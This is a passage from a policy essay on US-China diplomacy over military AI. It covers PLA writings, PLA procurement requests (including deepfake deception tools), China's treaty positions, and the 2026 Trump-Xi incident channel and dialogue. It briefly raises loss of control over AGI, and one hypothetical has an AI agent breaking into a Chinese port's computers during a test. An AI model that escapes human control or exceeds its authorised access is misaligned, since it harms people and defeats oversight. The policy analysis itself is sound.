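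Serving officials also discuss loss of control. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Xi called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. These statements show that a Chinese official can raise the subject without departing from policy. MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected them because they were encouraging, so its memo is not evidence of how typical they are.

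### What military writers tell their own side

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's official newspaper, published an article on AGI by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. Both are military academics at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. In 2016, he warned that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up.

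Rong and Hu expect AGI not only to improve existing weapons but to speed up science itself, and so to change war far more than engines or computer networks did. They discuss the hope that better intelligence would prevent wars by reducing mistakes about an enemy's strength, but think it could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI gave attackers an advantage, the best defence would be to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas.

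Rong and Hu also describe a problem that Fu does not address. An army that refuses to let AGI fire weapons loses much of its value as a deterrent, but allowing it gives a machine control over human lives. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and they ask whether people could control a powerful AGI. They conclude that AI must remain under human control, but they also tell their readers to study AGI to avoid falling behind, and to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy that has it.

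This essay appeared in a forum for military theory and is not a policy decision, although the newspaper's editors check that articles fit the positions of the party and the army. The translator found no follow-up and says that later Chinese military writing turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models.

A broader survey suggests that the worries, at least, are common. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, examined about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military AI, including 40 on its use in commanders' decisions and 27 on uncrewed weapons. Many warned that weapons might escape control, that biased data might cause malfunctions, or that a war might move faster than political leaders could decide. Takagi concludes that the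 PLA is deeply aware of these dangers.

Officers who know the dangers may still accept them. Some of the articles describe three stages in which AI first advises commanders, then drafts their plans, and finally dominates battlefield decisions. Others argue that new forms of war could make today's problems irrelevant, just as cars ended London's horse manure problem. That is a poor reason for confidence, because until then an army has to fight with the systems it has, and its drones could attack the wrong people.

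### Intelligentization and what the army wants to buy

The Chinese military calls its effort to build AI into weapons, command and operations "intelligentization", the stage after mechanization and informatization. In the first stage, for example, an air-defence unit would get truck-mounted radars and missile launchers. In the second, a network would let every crew see the same aircraft. In the third, software would sort the aircraft, predict where they were going and recommend which launcher should fire.

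China's top leadership supports this programme. According to Takagi, Xi used the word three times at the Communist Party congress in October 2022. Qi Haotian, an academic at Peking University, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that AI is important to Xi's plan to make the PLA a world-class military by mid-century.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the best public evidence of what intelligentization means in practice. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (notices inviting companies to bid for work) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, and translated them with a language model. They then read a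 large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese, and concentrated on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

The requests cover war on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to recognise submarines by sound, help torpedoes home in on targets, spot camouflaged soldiers or work out a satellite's orbit. Many of the requests concern the sea and space, where the PLA seems to want to counter American strengths.

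Several notices were for deception tools. One was for a system that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and replace faces in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also asked for software to detect such fakes, so part of its interest is defensive. But the requests for deception tools conflict with the kind of restraint that participants in the unofficial talks have discussed. If the PLA used such tools in a crisis, the two governments would find it much harder to trust each other's messages.

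The requests for decision aids bear most directly on human control. According to Probasco and colleagues, many armies want such systems, but the PLA has an additional motive because it distrusts its own officers' judgment. This is worrying even if an officer always gives the final order, because an army that buys software out of doubt about its officers' judgment is unlikely to encourage them to overrule the software.

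The study has important limits:

- It covers only public documents. Secret projects could be more advanced, or more tightly restricted.
- A request shows what the army wanted, and not what a company delivered or what troops now use.
- Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.
- "AI-related" is a broad category that includes virtual reality and factory robots, so the figure of 9,000 does not mean 9,000 AI weapons.
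- The notices are no longer online and the authors do not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check the quotations.

The study also leaves most requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles to later reports. This gap matters for judging Fu, because those requests are the most likely to show whether the PLA wants weapons that choose and attack targets without people. The study therefore shows that the PLA wants AI throughout its operations, but not whether it intends to give up human control.

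The army has awarded contracts for AI as well as requesting it. A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, identified 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. Those contracts don't prove that the products worked. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which drew on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, found that Chinese defence experts saw AI as a chance to catch up with or surpass the United States, but also described serious obstacles to developing and using it.

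### What China has agreed to and declined

China's formal position on military AI is cautious in tone but leaves the army a lot of freedom. In a 2021 position paper, the foreign ministry raised the long-term security and ethical risks of military AI. In its 2025 submission, it said that weapons must be under human control and that people must bear final responsibility for them. It also asked countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian similarly called for prudence and said that weapons should always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*.

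The wording about absolute advantage would forbid less than it seems to. The PLA could buy everything in the Georgetown study and say it only wanted to offset American submarines and satellites. The United States could use the same defence, since it does not describe its aim as absolute advantage over China's legitimate security.

China is willing to discuss a treaty banning autonomous weapons that have all five features on its list, including having no human intervention and no way to be stopped. It suggests the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a model. It opposes broader bans because they might weaken countries' legitimate defences. It wants each country to choose its own rules for weapons that people can suspend at any time.

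This leaves a gap between the two categories. For example, a drone that attacked only tanks but that nobody could recall after launch would not be "acceptable", because people could not stop it. The proposed ban would not cover it either, because it would not kill regardless of target. Many of the weapons that worry diplomats could fall into this gap, and China does not say what should happen to them.

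China has endorsed some broad statements on military AI but not others. It endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in The Hague in 2023, but not the "Blueprint for Action" from the second, held in Seoul in 2024. It also did not join the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. In February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the text from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 supporters that month, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45 states.

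China's absence from a declaration does not show which part it rejected. Attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made some governments hesitate to sign the A Coruña text (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Beijing may also prefer the UN, where it can help write the rules, to texts that other governments have drafted. But UN talks on weapons are slow, so this preference would also suit a country that wants to avoid specific commitments.

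Neither Løvold nor CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names China among the countries that weakened the November 2026 agreement on autonomous weapons in Geneva. This counts in Beijing's favour, but a government can avoid openly opposing a treaty if it expects others to block it.

### Messaging or a real signal

The essays may be mere messaging. Articles about restraint improve China's reputation without requiring it to give anything up, and may persuade Americans to relax their controls on chips. *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, took a similar view of the 2021 position paper, arguing that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible country. The essays may instead reflect the access Fu and her colleagues have to officials, and show that some people close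 to power are worried about AI and would accept limits.

The two readings lead to different predictions:

| Evidence | If the essays are messaging | If they are a real signal |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The warnings appear mostly in texts for foreigners | Similar warnings appear in Chinese, for officials and officers |
| Timing | The appeals grow when American controls tighten and fade if they end | The appeals continue whatever happens to the controls |
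| Demands | Other countries have to give things up | China offers to give something up as well |
| Inspection | China avoids outside checks | China accepts at least a few |
| Military practice | The army buys and uses AI as it would have anyway | New rules limit some purchases or uses |

The intended audiences suggest that the essays do reflect how the Chinese state and military approach AI. *PLA Daily* has warned Chinese officers about many of the same dangers that Fu describes to foreigners, and Xue spoke to the party's own newspaper. Foreigners can read both papers, so this isn't evidence of what officials say privately, but 370 articles on military theory seem unlikely to be aimed at influencing American export policy.

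The evidence on demands and inspection better supports reading the essays as messaging. Fu asks Washington to stop blocking Chinese technology but offers no comparable Chinese concession. China's 2022 paper leaves most weapons to national rules, with no outside inspection. The strongest evidence against this reading is the Venice statement Fu signed, which calls for ways to check whether countries keep their promises. But she signed it as an individual, which did not commit the government.

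Fu began writing about AI in 2019, before the Biden administration's chip controls, so she cannot have started in order to get those controls lifted. But Washington was already restricting some Chinese technology companies, and American restrictions have since become a larger part of her argument. The procurement notices show that the army is buying AI, but it could still be quietly limiting how it uses it.

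Both readings can be right. Fu may sincerely fear loss of control and also see that the fear makes a good argument against chip controls. Different parts of the state may also want different things. A diplomat gains from a reputation for restraint, while an admiral who has to find American submarines gains from better software. If the two disagreed, Fu's background would make her a better guide to the diplomat's view than to the admiral's.

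Which reading is right matters for policy because of what each side might trade. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for models that DeepSeek had trained on American hardware. They argue that relaxing export controls would make it easier for the PLA to build these systems. If the essays are only messaging, Washington would give up something valuable in return for words. This is a reason to be careful about chips, but it doesn't rule out talks about accidents or testing, which would require the United States to give up much less.

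### The comparison with American policy

Fu's defenders can reply that the United States also talks about responsibility while deploying AI quickly. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Washington's Political Declaration calls for safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. Yet the US military uses an AI system called Maven to support decisions. The US government also declined to endorse the A Coruña text, and American diplomats helped weaken the one in Geneva.

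Probasco and colleagues want the Pentagon to buy and test AI faster, partly because of the Chinese requests they found, and they also want American officials to discuss the responsible use of decision aids with China. Few American readers would take that advice as proof of bad faith. By the same standard, the PLA's requests do not prove that Chinese calls for human control are insincere.

The reply is weaker as a defence of Chinese practice, because hypocrisy in Washington would not make Beijing's promises more reliable. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi presents American and Chinese efforts at restraint as similar, but his main American example is a directive to the Pentagon's own staff, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. His Chinese examples are position papers and initiatives addressed to other countries.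 The directive permits a great deal and a president can change it, but Chinese negotiators can at least read it and ask whether the Pentagon is following it. Qi cites no public Chinese rule that American negotiators could use in the same way.

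## Have the essays and dialogues changed what the two governments do?

The Chinese and American governments have taken up a few of the ideas that former officials discussed, but the public record does not show that the former officials caused this. The closest match is a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi opened an official dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither government has explained what its armed forces will do differently, and Washington has tightened the technology restrictions that Fu wants it to lift.

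### From Geneva to Busan

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials held only one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that the meeting focused on military uses of AI and that the delegations were mismatched. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade.

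Ryan Hass, a longtime member of the Brookings team, called the meeting "shambolic" on the Brookings podcast. He said nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork, so each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. These accounts come from Americans who were not in the delegations. A Chinese diplomat might say that trade belonged on the agenda, since Beijing regards American chip controls as an attempt to contain China.

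Six months later, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, the two leaders agreed on a much narrower point, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Each thought the rule sensible for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it.

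This made the statement easy to agree on, but it also limits its effect. The statement provides no means of inspection, and it covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles, a president with eight minutes to respond would still control the decision, but could order a launch because of the false report.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to calm a trade dispute. Xi mentioned AI as one of several possible areas for cooperation, but no official talks on it followed that year. Talks in September 2026 were the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

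### The summits of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. Their governments described it differently from the start. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

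Xi addressed a much wider audience in his July speech in Shanghai, where he called for measures against loss of control over AI. At the same conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). The speech shows that Xi shares one of Fu's worries, but Chinese diplomats had already voiced it at the UN three years earlier.

The first exchange under the new arrangement took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to China Central Television (2026). It was part of a round of trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

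The two leaders were of similar rank, which avoided one of the problems in Geneva. But both men are economic officials, and it is unclear how many technical experts they brought. Holding the talks as part of trade negotiations also makes it easier for either side to exchange safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips.

During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, Trump and Xi approved a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs.

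The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so it does not mean that the talks are only about systems far more capable than people. China's announcement of the same dialogue that day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used the term "artificial intelligence" instead.

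They also left the incident channel largely undefined. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report. Nearly two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese port's computers during a test and the company noticed six hours later, the public texts would not settle whether Washington had to tell Beijing, or how soon.

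On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Reuters, which reported the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), added that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Analysts saw the new curbs as a test of a fragile détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

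Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

In China's account, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but the account mentions no military agreement and gives Chinese officers no rule about military operations.

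Bessent also left unclear which military decisions require a human. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but then ruled out autonomy only for "major" actions. A drone that fired on a patrol boat without orders would violate the first statement but perhaps not the second, even though the shot could start a war. By late November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

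In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the dialogue round due in November had taken place. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Comparing the proposals with the official texts

The table compares what former officials and their colleagues proposed with what the two governments have announced. "Adopted" means a joint statement contains the substance of the proposal. "Echoed" means the governments have announced something weaker or on a related subject, or only one of them has described it. "Ignored" means the proposal is missing from public accounts of the summits, although officials may have discussed it in private.

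| Proposal | Closest official step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the final decision to use nuclear weapons (Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published April 2024) | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Adopted |
| Humans are accountable for that decision (same dialogue) | None | Ignored |
| Human oversight of AI-enabled weapons (Fu and Allen, 2020) | Human involvement in major military action, in Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Echoed |
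| AI-enabled weapons respect distinction and proportionality (Fu and Allen) | None | Ignored |
| Off-limits targets and data (Fu and Allen) | None | Ignored |
| A standard way to make contact after an AI accident (Kahl, 2025) and a hotline for anomalies (Qi, 2026) | Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Echoed |
| Exchange of testing principles for military AI (Kahl) | Exchange of testing methods for advanced models, which Bessent expects | Echoed |
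| Notice of exercises with AI-enabled systems (Kahl) | None | Ignored |
| No faked official messages and no AI interference with nuclear command (Kahl) | None | Ignored |
| Red lines for developers and an international register of advanced models (statements Fu signed in 2024) | None | Ignored |
| An end to American efforts to block Chinese technology (Fu, 2025) | Tighter American chip rules, November 2026 | Ignored |

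The governments have accepted general principles and a way to contact each other, but nothing that would rule out a particular target or require an army to reveal its plans. Two wary governments would do roughly the same even if no former official had written about AI, because human control and hotlines are old ideas in arms control. A detail peculiar to one proposal, such as Qi's five-part form for reporting an anomaly, would be better evidence of influence, but the official announcements have included no such detail.

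Official statements also resemble the essays and dialogues less than they seem to. Kahl and Qi were thinking of military accidents, such as a missile battery that fires by mistake. Bessent has described a channel for serious incidents involving each side's AI models, which could include a commercial system helping criminals. An officer who used that channel to report a runaway drone might reach an economic official rather than a military one.

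Even the nuclear statement is weak evidence that the essays and dialogues changed policy. Hass and Kahl published the principle of human control over nuclear decisions seven months before the presidents endorsed it, and the teams may have discussed it in private long before that. But it was already US policy by 2022, so the American side did not need to learn it from Brookings. The dialogue could have mattered more in Beijing, where Chinese experts might have reported that the Americans wanted a simple statement and were not setting a trap. There is no public evidence that they did, and the Chinese centre's account of the talks that April did not mention nuclear weapons.

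### Credit and rival explanations

The participants make modest claims. On the podcast, neither Hass nor his colleague R. David Edelman claimed that the dialogue had drafted an official text. This modesty counts in their favour, because people who run or pay for such talks have an interest in seeming useful.

Edelman described a benefit that comparing texts would not reveal. He had heard from Beijing that AI was moving faster than the Chinese government could keep up with, and he considered this an important admission. An American official who learned of it would know that the other side was worried too, and might then consider official talks worthwhile.

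MacCarthy and Schonander explain the revival of official talks differently, calling Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 the turning point. The model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Instead, the company set up Project Glasswing to help organisations protect their systems. The project, which has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, included no Chinese institution, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

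About five weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to talks. The unofficial dialogue had gone on for nearly seven years without leading to regular official talks. Bessent first described the talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state groups, which also fits the alarm over cyberattacks better than Fu and Allen's worries about weapons. But the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed misuse by non-state groups in February, two months before the announcement. The alarm probably explains why the governments acted when they did, though the dialogue may have given both of them people who had already thought about the problem.

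Many others were urging similar steps. MacCarthy and Schonander had called on the leaders to restart talks shortly before the summit, and they write that the two nations "seized the chance". Timing alone is not enough to credit Fu, since it would support their claim equally well.

The leaders also had political reasons. Hass observed that when two presidents announce talks in May, knowing they will meet again in September, they create an expectation of progress. An incident channel with few details was an easy way to meet that expectation. Bessent counted the Shenzhen agreement on human involvement among the major achievements of Trump's trip. In China's account of the same meeting, Xi's remark on AI comes soon after his praise for cooperation against drugs and fraud, as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship.

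Chinese state media and commentators favor the view that Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. According to Asia Times, they pointed especially to the 28 partnerships China formed in Shanghai in July. The two presidents had already decided on talks in May, so those partnerships can't explain the decision, though a more general fear of losing ground might have played a part.

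### How much should the official talks cover?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining. Each government would share how it tests models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure, and neither would have to do anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and would not press China to abandon open models, which Fu has defended. The two sides could still work together to make those models safer.

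Like Sheehan's plan, this exchange avoids the problem of cheating, but each country would do only what it already wanted to. The exchange also carries a risk, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid reveals which attacks the testers worry about, and perhaps which ones they cannot stop. Experts would probably hold back their best tests, which are the ones the other side most needs.

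Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should aim for safety agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development, along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter chip controls but would keep them out of the safety talks. Unlike an exchange of advice, limits could restrain a government that would otherwise take risks. But Beijing is unlikely to accept a deal that limits China more than the United States while Washington also restricts China's access to chips. The agreement would need inspections too, and the two governments have not even publicly agreed on what counts as an incident.

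Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes something in between, a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biological security, military escalation, the theft of models and use by third parties. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase of talks. Two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, which is part of such a mechanism, but not on the red lines that would determine when officials should use it.

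Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre is closer to MacCarthy and Schonander. In her 2026 article *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, she presents safety as an area where the two countries can still cooperate. But her earlier reply to Sisson made basic trust the condition for progress, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander expect the exchanges themselves to build a minimum of trust. Starting with exchanges is more practical for officials who have to meet now, because they can compare testing methods while they still distrust each other.

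The scientists' statements that Fu signed go well beyond all of these, calling for an international body and for red lines that it could verify. The Trump administration has rejected that direction. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. An exchange of testing methods could be compatible with that position, but a binding limit on advanced models could not be unless Washington and Beijing agreed on it between themselves and each enforced it at home.
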